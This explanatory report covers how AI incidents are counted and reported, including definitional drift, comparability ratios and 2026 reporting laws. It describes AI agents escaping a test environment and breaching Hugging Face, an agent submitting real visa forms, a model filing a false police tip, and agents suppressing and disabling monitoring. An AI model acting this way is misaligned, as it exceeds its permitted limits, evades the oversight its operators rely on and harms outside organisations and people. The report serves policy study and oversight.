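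Mengesha and colleagues show how much the unit matters. They begin with a question in a fixed form: among a given group, with a given opportunity for harm, how many harmful events occur in a given period? In their main example, the group is chatbot conversations with people in the United States, and the opportunity arises when the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harmful event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The unit is therefore a conversation, not a death or a user.

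They then had a language model search the AI Incident Database for matching entries and estimate a range for the number of harms behind each. They also searched the US cases in the OECD monitor that involved chatbots or generated content, and checked the matches by hand.

| What the analyst counts | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
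| Harms those entries stand for | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| Entries about an individual case | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | nearly 10 times |
| OECD cases left after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | 3 times |

Six of the twelve entries for 2025 describe individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three describe safety tests in which researchers got a chatbot to give harmful replies. The last three are about whole populations: a warning from the American Psychological Association, a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and a survey of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. The OpenAI statement and the survey account for almost all of the increase from 2 harms to between 10,014 and 110,025.

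None of the growth figures is a good measure of what happened. The individual cases are comparable with one another, but there are very few. The large range depends on whether OpenAI happened to publish a statistic that year and a volunteer happened to submit it. Mengesha and colleagues treat the database's count only as a minimum, and estimate how common such conversations are from usage data.

The safest approach is to make one record per event, with separate fields for the number of people harmed and the number of news stories. Statements about populations are often better evidence than individual cases, but they belong in a different file because adding them to a list of cases doesn't produce a meaningful total.

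### How the rule moves

A record whose rule changes can show a rise or fall when nothing has changed in the world. This is *definitional drift*.

John Graunt had to work out whether rickets was a new disease or only a new name for an old one. It first appears in London's bills of mortality in 1634, with 14 deaths. If the disease was old, earlier deaths from it must have been recorded under another heading, and the most similar one was "livergrown", meaning an enlarged liver. A mere change of name should have moved deaths out of that heading. But livergrown deaths fell only from 82 in 1633 to 77 in 1634, so with the 14 rickets deaths included, the combined total rose from 82 to 91.

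Graunt called this a faint argument and looked at more years. By 1660 rickets had reached 521 deaths and livergrown had fallen to 15, so searchers had evidently moved some deaths from one heading to the other. But the two totaled 536, while livergrown alone had exceeded 100 only once. He concluded that rickets was a new disease. We now know from skeletons that it is much older, though it may well have become more common in his time. Adding the old and new headings is still a good first check. It fails when the deaths came from a heading that nobody thought to include, and the bills listed infant deaths under several vague headings.

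In January 1993, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) deliberately changed its rule for counting AIDS cases. Until then, an American with HIV counted as a case only after developing one of a list of illnesses, such as a rare form of pneumonia. The CDC added three illnesses to the list and also began counting anyone with HIV whose level of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, had fallen below 200 per microlitre of blood. Reported cases among adults and adolescents more than doubled, from 49,016 in 1992 to 103,500 in 1993.

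The CDC could explain the jump because the reports recorded which condition each patient had met. Of the 1993 cases, 55,432 qualified only through the additions, leaving 48,068 under the old criteria, about 2% fewer than the year before. The 48,068 is slightly too low, because a patient reported in March on the basis of a blood test might have developed one of the older illnesses by October and would then have counted in 1993 under the old rule too. The first year of the new rule also included people whose CD4 count had dropped years earlier. As that backlog cleared, reported cases fell to about 80,000 in 1994, but the epidemic had not shrunk by a fifth.

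The CDC had good reason for the change because the blood count identified seriously ill people the old list missed. European countries adopted the three illnesses but not the blood count, so American and European figures were no longer comparable.

**Crashes of automated vehicles.** The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report these crashes since 2021. Under the earlier rule, as the law firm Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) explains, any injury or property damage made a crash reportable if the automated driving system had been on in the preceding 30 seconds. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 narrowed this. A crash now has to involve at least one of the following:

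- property damage above a threshold, which the trade magazine FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) gives as $1,000
- a death, or someone being taken to hospital
- a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an air bag deploying
- a vehicle needing a tow

The crashes that dropped out are therefore those that caused some damage or injury but met none of these conditions, such as one that only scraped a bumper. A crash that did slight damage and bruised a passenger's shoulder also dropped out if the passenger then went home.

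Summaries of the change can mislead. FleetOwner lists the $1,000 damage threshold as an added requirement, which suggests that companies must report more, but they previously had to report damage of any amount. The Automotive Service Association, a repair-trade body, says that crashes below $1,000 no longer need reporting, but companies must still report a crash in which a car knocks over a cyclist, even if the car is undamaged.

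The amendment also reduced duplicate reporting. Earlier versions required several companies, such as a vehicle's manufacturer and its operator, to report the same crash. NHTSA's official notice ended this requirement except where the companies have different information. A spreadsheet with one row per report would therefore have fewer rows even if every crash remained reportable.

NHTSA sensibly keeps the reports from before and after the amendment in separate files. Anyone who joins them will see an apparent improvement in the summer of 2025, even if the vehicles became no safer. A fair comparison would first merge duplicate reports and then count only crashes that both rules cover, such as those with an air bag deployment or a tow. It would leave out minor collisions but measure the same thing throughout.

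**Drift in the AI databases.** The AI Incident Database openly uses what it calls "adaptive criteria" because AI has no settled definition, and McGregor wrote in June 2026 that it was still constantly refining them. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues said that the database had chosen to record harms to society as incidents, such as a finding that YouTube disproportionately recommended videos alleging election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Under the October 2026 guide, studies that report a pattern without identifying particular events are classed as issues rather than incidents, so a similar finding submitted today would probably not enter the count.

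The guide's new rules apply to new entries and to old ones that an editor is actively revising, while wider clean-ups are left for a planned project. That is a reasonable way to use scarce volunteers, but entries from different years have therefore met different criteria. Of the twelve entries on chatbots and self-harm, the three safety tests and some of the population statements might well fail the current criteria.

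A company's total can also change without any new incidents. If the database has listed one firm under two names and an editor merges them, that firm's count rises.

A change of editor can have the same effect even if the written rule stays the same. Suppose a database receives 300 clear cases a year and 200 borderline ones. An editor who accepts half of the borderline cases counts 400 incidents. A successor who accepts 70% of them counts 440, an increase of 10%. The best protection is to have both editors judge the same few hundred submissions, without seeing each other's decisions, before the first editor leaves.

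Changing software, as the OECD monitor did when it moved to language models in November 2024, can also shift the count. The MIT tracker's developers have repeatedly revised their classifier in response to spot-checks, and have added three kinds of harm to the original ten: psychological harm, damage to people's ability to know what is true, and child sexual exploitation. A chart downloaded last year may not match today's, even for the same incidents. Analysts should save a dated copy of the data and note which classifier version produced the labels.

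### Classifying the same records twice

Compilers cannot keep a definition fixed forever, especially for a technology that changes as fast as AI, but they can measure how each change affects the count. Mortality statisticians have long had to do this, because every revision of the International Classification of Diseases moves some deaths from one cause to another. They classify the same set of records under both the old and new rules, then divide the new count for each cause by the old one to get a *comparability ratio*.

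Suppose an AI database has 1,000 submissions from one year, including those that its editors rejected. The old rule accepts 400 of them and the new rule accepts 460:

**comparability ratio = 460 / 400 = 1.15**

The database then multiplies its earlier counts by 1.15. If it recorded 200 incidents in 2023 under the old rule and 250 in 2026 under the new one, the apparent rise is 25%. Adjusting the 2023 count to 230 reduces the rise to about 9%.

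The sample must include the rejected submissions. An analyst who rechecked only the 400 accepted ones could find some that the new rule excludes but none that it adds, so the ratio could never exceed 1.

The ratio is also an estimate. If the new rule dropped 20 of the old cases and added 80 others, the net gain is 60, with a standard error of about 10 (the square root of 20 + 80). The ratio plausibly lies between about 1.10 and 1.20. Applying that range to the 200 incidents of 2023 gives 220 to 240, so the real rise could be from 4% to 14%.

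When the United States moved to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases in 1999, its National Center for Health Statistics had already coded the deaths of 1996 under both the ninth and the tenth. The tenth revision attributed about 1.55 times as many deaths to Alzheimer's disease as the ninth, mainly because it moved some other dementia deaths into that category. Recorded Alzheimer's deaths nearly doubled, from about 22,700 in 1998 to 44,500 in 1999. Multiplying the 1998 figure by 1.55 gives roughly 35,300, which reduces the rise to 26%. For influenza and pneumonia the ratio was about 0.70, so an uncorrected series would have shown a large fall that was mostly an effect of the new rules.

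Double coding used to require a lot of clerical work. Mylius points out that a language model can now apply a new classification to old incident records, so coding an entire archive under both rules takes little work. The analyst should use the same version of the model for both runs, because otherwise the ratio will reflect a change of model as well as the change of rule. People should also check a sample of the model's classifications.

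The method fails when the old files lack the facts needed to apply the new rule. NHTSA's old form recorded whether a crash had damaged property, but not what the damage cost, so nobody can reliably apply a $1,000 threshold to the earlier reports. The AIDS files had a worse gap because people with a low CD4 count but none of the listed illnesses had not counted as AIDS cases, so many of them had no case report to reclassify.

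A single ratio can also mislead when the mix of incidents has changed. If the 400 incidents in the example were 300 vehicle crashes and 100 chatbot cases, and the new rule left the crashes unchanged but raised the chatbot cases to 160, the overall ratio would still be 1.15. For an earlier year with 95 crashes and 5 chatbot cases, that ratio would give an adjusted total of 115, but the correct total is 95 + (5 × 1.6) = 103. Using a separate ratio for each kind of incident avoids this error, as long as each kind has enough records.

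The ratio also doesn't capture changes in what people submit. If a database's operators announce that they now welcome near misses, volunteers will start submitting near misses they would once have ignored. Reclassifying last year's submissions will underestimate the effect of this change, because those near misses were never submitted. It is better to show a break in the chart than to join the two series with a correction that nobody can check.

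Compilers who want to keep the option of double coding need to store the events they reject. If the OECD's relabelling of its older entries leaves out the events its earlier software discarded, it can remove entries that were wrongly included but can't restore events that were wrongly rejected. The early years would then show too few incidents, and the growth since then would look steeper than it was.

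## Who must report, at what threshold and how fast

Companies that run AI systems often know of failures that never reach the news or the incident databases. A legal reporting duty requires them to tell an authority about some of these failures. How many they must report depends on which companies the law covers, which events trigger the duty, and when the deadline starts to run.

### Seven design choices

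Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, medicines and pesticides. They describe any such system by seven choices:

- its goal, which may be to learn from failures or to hold someone responsible
- who submits reports and who receives them
- whether it covers safety, security or rights
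- how far the danger must have progressed before anyone has to report
- whether reporting is compulsory or voluntary
- who gets to know the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does next, such as sharing lessons, carrying out an audit or taking legal action

The goal of a reporting system constrains most of the other choices. People report their own mistakes more freely to someone who can't punish them, so US aviation separates mandatory from voluntary reporting. Airlines must report certain accidents to the regulator, while pilots and other staff can report lesser mistakes to a voluntary scheme run by NASA. NASA has no power over airlines and removes names from the reports, which the regulator mostly can't use as evidence. The scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975. A US railway scheme modelled on it attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that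 AI companies would join such a scheme more readily, because these companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says that the same reports should give early warning of dangerous patterns and hold companies accountable. Wei and Heim found few systems that combine the two, because the goals tend to require opposite designs. A company that expects its report to be used against it has a reason to have its lawyers word it cautiously.

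Who must report matters because knowledge of a harm is usually scattered. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a public authority. Similarly, if an AI diagnostic tool misreads scans, the hospital may notice long before the developer does. Under the EU's AI Act, the hospital must tell the developer, which must tell the authority. If hospitals passed on 60% of the failures they saw and developers reported 70% of those, the authority would hear of 42%.

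Collecting reports from several sources helps, although someone has to match the duplicates. The US aviation regulator gets most of its reports of aircraft hitting birds and other animals through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add details to another 7% that someone else also filed.

Wei and Heim also distinguish four stages of danger. If an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, tends to look for ways out of its test environment, that tendency is a hazard. Connecting the test computer to the internet creates a hazardous situation. If the agent tries to get out and a firewall stops it, that is a near miss, and if it gets out and damages another company's computers, that is a harm event. Current laws mostly require reports only of harm events, and only when the harm is severe.

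### The rules in December 2026

The AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Both use the same definition of a serious incident. It is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

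- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 has had hardly any practical effect so far because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 EU law that amended the AI Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not postpone the duty in Article 55, which began in August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the models Article 55 covers, has had enforcement powers since August 2026.

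The number of serious incidents reported in the EU will therefore jump at the end of 2027 even if AI does no more harm, because thousands more companies will start reporting. Britain's count of infectious disease cases rose for the same reason in the 1890s, as more districts adopted the notification act.

Article 55 requires only that a company report "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets the deadlines in days.

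California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in force since January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and requires them to report a *critical safety incident*. There are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
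- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

"Catastrophic" here means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's wording but has a shorter deadline.

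No federal law imposes a comparable general duty. In October 2026 the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) issued voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The guidance uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI. It defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

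| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority; no routine publication |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office; no routine publication |
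| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Largely as in California | 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services; yearly report |
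| US federal guidance | Organisations training or testing advanced agents, voluntarily | Control incident or near miss | None binding | NIST, NSA and CISA; the guidance encourages companies to share information publicly |

The European and federal definitions differ in the kind of event they cover as well as in its severity. The EU defines incidents by the harm that occurred and accepts many causes, so a fatal error by a medical system counts even if the system was doing what its operator wanted. The federal agencies count events in which an agent exceeded its limits, even if nobody outside the company was affected. Their definition excludes anything a person told the system to do, even if that person was an attacker who gave it hidden instructions. It would therefore exclude nearly all of the many scams and deepfakes in the AI Incident Database. Because the two definitions cover such different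 events, adding EU reports to federal ones would produce a total with no clear meaning.

A single incident can also produce several reports. Under the code of practice, a company sends a first report, updates it at least every four weeks until the problem is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident that takes ten weeks to resolve would produce at least four reports. Wei and Heim favour phased reports for severe incidents because an authority can start work before anyone knows the cause, but anyone compiling statistics has to count each incident only once.

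### The break-in at Hugging Face

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online for other developers. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when the models escaped the test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly and notified the AI Office.

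California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nobody died or was injured, and no public account suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion. The definition's deception clause doesn't require an injury, but breaking out of a test environment isn't necessarily deceiving the developer, and the state would also have to find a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

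Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted his original bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of several listed ways, including a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested. The breach would have been much more likely to qualify as reportable under that wording.

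Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to notify the EU. Of the four harms in the AI Act, only serious harm to property seems to plausibly fit, and a break-in that exposes or disrupts a company's systems may not damage property in the ordinary sense. But the code of practice sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so its drafters evidently thought some of them qualify.

The AI Act may also not cover the breach, because OpenAI's models escaped during a test and the act does not apply to research, testing and development carried out before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this as the main open question, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, also reports that lawyers contest the act's reach. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the breach was reportable but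 that future incidents may not be. The AI Office has acted as though it has jurisdiction. It asked OpenAI for more information about the breach, and asked Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It did so after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

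At least two other incidents involving OpenAI's agents became public that September. Independent researchers said that in May the agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the rest. In the other incident, agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no official EU report on either incident. The article infers that the company may be interpreting the duty to report fairly narrowly.

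There are three known incidents and one EU report. California's threshold would probably have produced no reports. Under the federal definition, the Hugging Face breach clearly counts, and the other two incidents might. These figures mainly reflect the reporting threshold rather than how often OpenAI's agents misbehaved.

Outsiders also struggle to count confidential reports. On 8 September, Hennis (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI had reported the German website to the Commission. Ten days later, Euractiv said that the company had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the website. Euractiv is more likely to be right, since it had a Commission spokesperson's confirmation of what OpenAI had and hadn't filed on RubyGems, and had already covered the other two cases itself. A public list giving only the date and subject of each report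 would have shown which account was right.

### When the clock starts

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by models it had been testing. In one test, a model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic's testing produced 20 incomplete visa applications in this way. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

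EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and the other 19 to August. These could be counted as one incident with a single cause, two episodes, or twenty unauthorised submissions. The federal definition uses the word "occurrence" but doesn't settle which count is right, so a regulator that wants comparable figures from several companies would have to decide.

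Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it used a police tip form on one of these pages to claim that it had seen someone matching the description, although the website gave no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

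According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic: Claude Sent Philadelphia Police False Murder Tip* (2026), Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data or buying anything, but not from using forms. The federal definition covers implicit limits as well as explicit ones, so the tip probably counts as a control incident. In a similar case, another company could plausibly argue that its agent had broken no rule.

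None of the deadlines in the table limits how long a company can take to discover an incident. California's 15 days start when a developer discovers one, and the European deadlines start when the company becomes aware of one. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, about eleven weeks after the model sent it. The police called the delay unacceptable. Yet if the tip had been grave enough to fall under either law, Anthropic could have reported it on time, because the nine or ten weeks before it detected the tip would not have counted.

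A company with poor monitoring therefore has longer to report, and one that does no monitoring may never have to report at all. A reporting form should ask for three dates: when the incident happened, when the company found it, and when the company told the authority. The gap between the first two dates measures how well a company monitors its systems, and an authority could publish the median gap across all companies without naming any of them. The federal agencies recommend monitoring for unexpected activity and testing the monitors, but companies don't have to follow this advice.

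The White House reacted more sharply than the agencies. Its new AI task force said companies must immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents and called this "not optional", according to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026). The task force then asked Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. The next day, the three agencies published voluntary guidance, so companies received two different messages within about a week.

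### How many reports to expect

Few companies train models large enough for Article 55 or SB 53 to apply, and most of their failures will fall below the reporting threshold. The authorities should expect a handful of reports a year, perhaps none in some years, which is too few for reliable statistics.

Suppose the true danger doubles from one year to the next, and a narrow threshold yields an average of two reports a year at the first level of danger and four at the second. If incidents occur independently, there is about a 27% chance that the second year's count will be no higher than the first's, so a regulator would miss the increase. The regulator could also easily see the count double when the danger had not changed. With a wider threshold that yields 200 reports and then 400, the rise would be unmistakable, provided that companies reported in the same way in both years.

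Confidentiality further limits what the public can learn from the figures. California's yearly summary must be anonymised and aggregated, and SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. If five companies file three reports in total, even a short description of each could identify the company, so the state may publish little more than the number of reports. The Hugging Face breach, the best-known incident of 2026, may not appear at all. A zero in the first summary would mean only that nobody reported an event that met the definition.

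With little extra work, the state could make the summary more useful by also publishing the number of companies covered and the number of reports it judged to be below the threshold. If accepted reports stayed at two while those below the threshold rose from five to fifty, either the models or companies' willingness to report would have changed. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, and a separate count of those reports would show whether outsiders are finding things that companies have not reported.

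Comparing countries will be harder. Mengesha and colleagues found no agreement on how to analyse AI incident data or compare them over time. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed sharing incident information as future work.

### Narrow or wide

One advantage of a narrow threshold, such as one limited to deaths, is that it produces more consistent statistics. Companies find it hard to overlook or hide a death, so the share of deaths they report should be high and fairly steady. But the number of near misses a company reports depends heavily on how closely it watches for them. A company that doubles its monitoring may report twice as many and look worse than a competitor that monitors nothing.

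The more common argument is about the burden of reporting. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the Commission's draft form for high-risk systems as extensive and the deadlines as short, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for companies that fail to comply. Reporting duties can also overlap. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 requirements to report cybersecurity incidents to 22 US federal agencies, some of them duplicates. An AI company whose agent breaks into a hospital's computers could have to file several reports on the same incident.

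Suppose the office that receives the reports has two analysts, and a proper assessment takes one of them a week. They can handle about 90 reports a year. If 400 arrive, more than 300 go unassessed, and an important one may be among them. Wei and Heim warn that reporting systems can be swamped with reports of doubtful value, including ordinary product complaints.

The first argument for a wide threshold is that grave harm is rare. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, about 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. Recording only major harm would have excluded more than 99% of those reports. The proportions may differ for AI, but the events described in this section that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 would all rank as harmless or moderate on such a scale. Regulators have still learned a good deal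 from them about what agents do when a test goes wrong.

Narrow or vague wording also makes reporting easier to avoid. Some US states exempted encrypted data from the duty to report data breaches, and companies relied on the exemption even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Similar arguments seem likely over whether an AI agent "deceived" its developer or merely used access that had been left open.

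*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research institute GovAI, recommends broad compulsory reporting that includes near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Covering incidents before release and inside companies matters because the Hugging Face breach, the visa applications and the police tip all came out of tests. Kara also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, better ways to trace an agent to its developer, rules on which data companies must preserve, trials of legal protection for early and candid reports, and checks that companies fix what failed and share the lessons. The EU currently requires neither outside investigations nor routine sharing of their findings.

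*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes the widest definition of an incident. A developer would have to make a detailed case that its system was safe for national security before releasing it. Any later event that weakened a claim in that case would be an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it. This definition would cover events that no lawmaker had thought to list. It would not work as a basis for statistics, because a developer that made more claims, or more precise ones, would have more incidents.

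Advice to California has been less specific about the threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which influenced SB 53, argued that reporting costs companies less than other kinds of regulation because they bear the cost only when something happens. It suggested requiring more paperwork for more severe incidents. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment on how to carry out such laws, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) urge California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They list how to sort incoming reports among the early decisions that will shape the system for years. Several people involved in the report have a stake in the outcome, because one author now works at the state office that receives the incident reports, another at Anthropic, and an adviser at OpenAI.

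Requiring more detail for more serious incidents seems the best answer to most of the objections. A company would send a full report within days if someone was seriously hurt or an agent broke into another organisation's systems. If a safeguard stopped an agent just in time, the company would send only a few lines on a standard form. The authority would read every full report but only a sample of the short ones. It would publish the two counts separately so that readers wouldn't mistake better monitoring of near misses for an increase in serious harm.

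Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice already do part of this work. Hennis points out that the code commits them to using information about near misses when they identify risks, and to reassessing their safety measures if near misses suggest that the risks have become unacceptable. A company can't do that without keeping some record of near misses. Sending the AI Office a yearly count, with the definition used and the number of test runs it was based on, would take a company perhaps a day's work.

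## Why incidents go unreported

When someone in a London house caught plague in 1665, the authorities marked the house and shut the whole household inside. Nobody could go out to work, and the healthy were confined with the sick. A family could escape this if the bill of mortality listed a plague death under another cause, and Bellhouse has almost no doubt that some families paid for a false entry.

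Other people besides the searchers who viewed the bodies altered the count. On 30 August 1665 a parish clerk told Samuel Pepys that nine people in his parish had died of plague that week but that he had reported only six. In that case the searchers had told the truth.

Hiding deaths probably explains only part of the shortfall. John Graunt estimated that the bills for 1625 put about 11,000 plague deaths under other causes, roughly a quarter of the true total. Bellhouse thinks that is too many to blame on bribery. In the plagues of 1603, 1625, 1636 and 1665, the error became very large once recorded plague deaths reached about 400 a week, which suggests the searchers had more bodies than they could examine. Families had just as much reason to hide a death in the earlier, quieter weeks. The timing doesn't rule out concealment, because exhausted searchers are also easier to fool.

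The evidence on syphilis points more clearly to concealment. Graunt, in *Natural and Political Observations*, noticed that the bills listed it as the cause of only 392 of 229,250 deaths, although a great many men were commonly said to have caught it. Nearly all of those deaths came from two parishes known for their most miserable brothels. He wrote that searchers elsewhere recorded the wasted bodies as consumption after a cup of ale and a fee of two groats instead of one, which cost the family an extra fourpence. Graunt concluded that the searchers named the disease only for "hated persons" and those whose noses it had eaten away. The figure of 392 was therefore too low and made syphilis look like a disease of outcasts.

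### The price of a report

People often won't make a report that costs them more than staying silent. For a company, the comparison looks like this:

**reporting pays if: cost of reporting < benefit of reporting + (chance of discovery × cost of being found out)**

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $2 million in lawsuits and lost customers and bring it no benefit. If it stays silent and someone finds out, the cost is $10 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, silence costs $1 million on average, so the company saves money by hiding the incident. If the chance is 30%, silence costs $3 million on average, so reporting is cheaper.

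Few companies make this calculation explicitly, and some report because their staff think they should. But companies have the least to lose by staying silent when only they can see what happened, as in a test, so a record that relies on companies to come forward will contain mostly incidents that would have become public anyway. The missing incidents won't resemble the recorded ones, so an analyst can't scale up the record and assume the proportions of each type of incident are right.

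### Written accounts as evidence

McGregor argued in June 2026 that the law gives AI companies a reason not to write incidents down. Someone suing for damages has to show harm, which an incident record documents. American courts let each side demand relevant documents from the other, so a victim's lawyer could obtain a company's frank internal explanation of what went wrong. This makes the companies that can best explain a failure the most reluctant to document it. He cites a trial in March 2026 in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction, while about two thousand similar cases awaited the result.

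McGregor bases this argument on years of talking to companies and doesn't measure how many records they avoid making. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warns that reporting could invite litigation. But Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, says a well-designed system would reduce litigation, because a company that took part, learned from other companies' incidents and made improvements would have evidence that it had acted reasonably.

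Both could be right, depending on what the company does next. The record of a fault shows care if the company then fixes it, but shows that the company knew if it releases the product anyway. Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* makes the second kind of accusation, that the company ignored and suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT. Recording faults is therefore riskiest when a company doesn't know how to fix them, and those are the faults outsiders most need to hear about.

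McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't add to the companies' liability. That could make products safer, but it wouldn't help anyone count incidents. For example, a rule that test agents must never submit live web forms prevents a repeat without showing how many forms the agents had submitted.

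### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and the testing practices behind it, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI had recently admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

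On those figures, the public knew of at most a third of the cases the company knew of. Outsiders rarely get to compare a company's own count with the public record. The ratio is rough, though, because one loss of control can involve a single agent or, as at Hugging Face, about 700. A company can also count only what it notices, and OpenAI says it learned of that breach from Hugging Face, days later.

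The suit could make other companies less candid, because Bonta uses OpenAI's own publications against it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two of them. In October, OpenAI reported that agents running inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published since the breach.

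A private suit filed four days earlier relies on disclosures in the same way. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought with Public Citizen and two other groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Its examples include the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic had disclosed. A lawyer at any of these companies might reasonably advise it to publish less.

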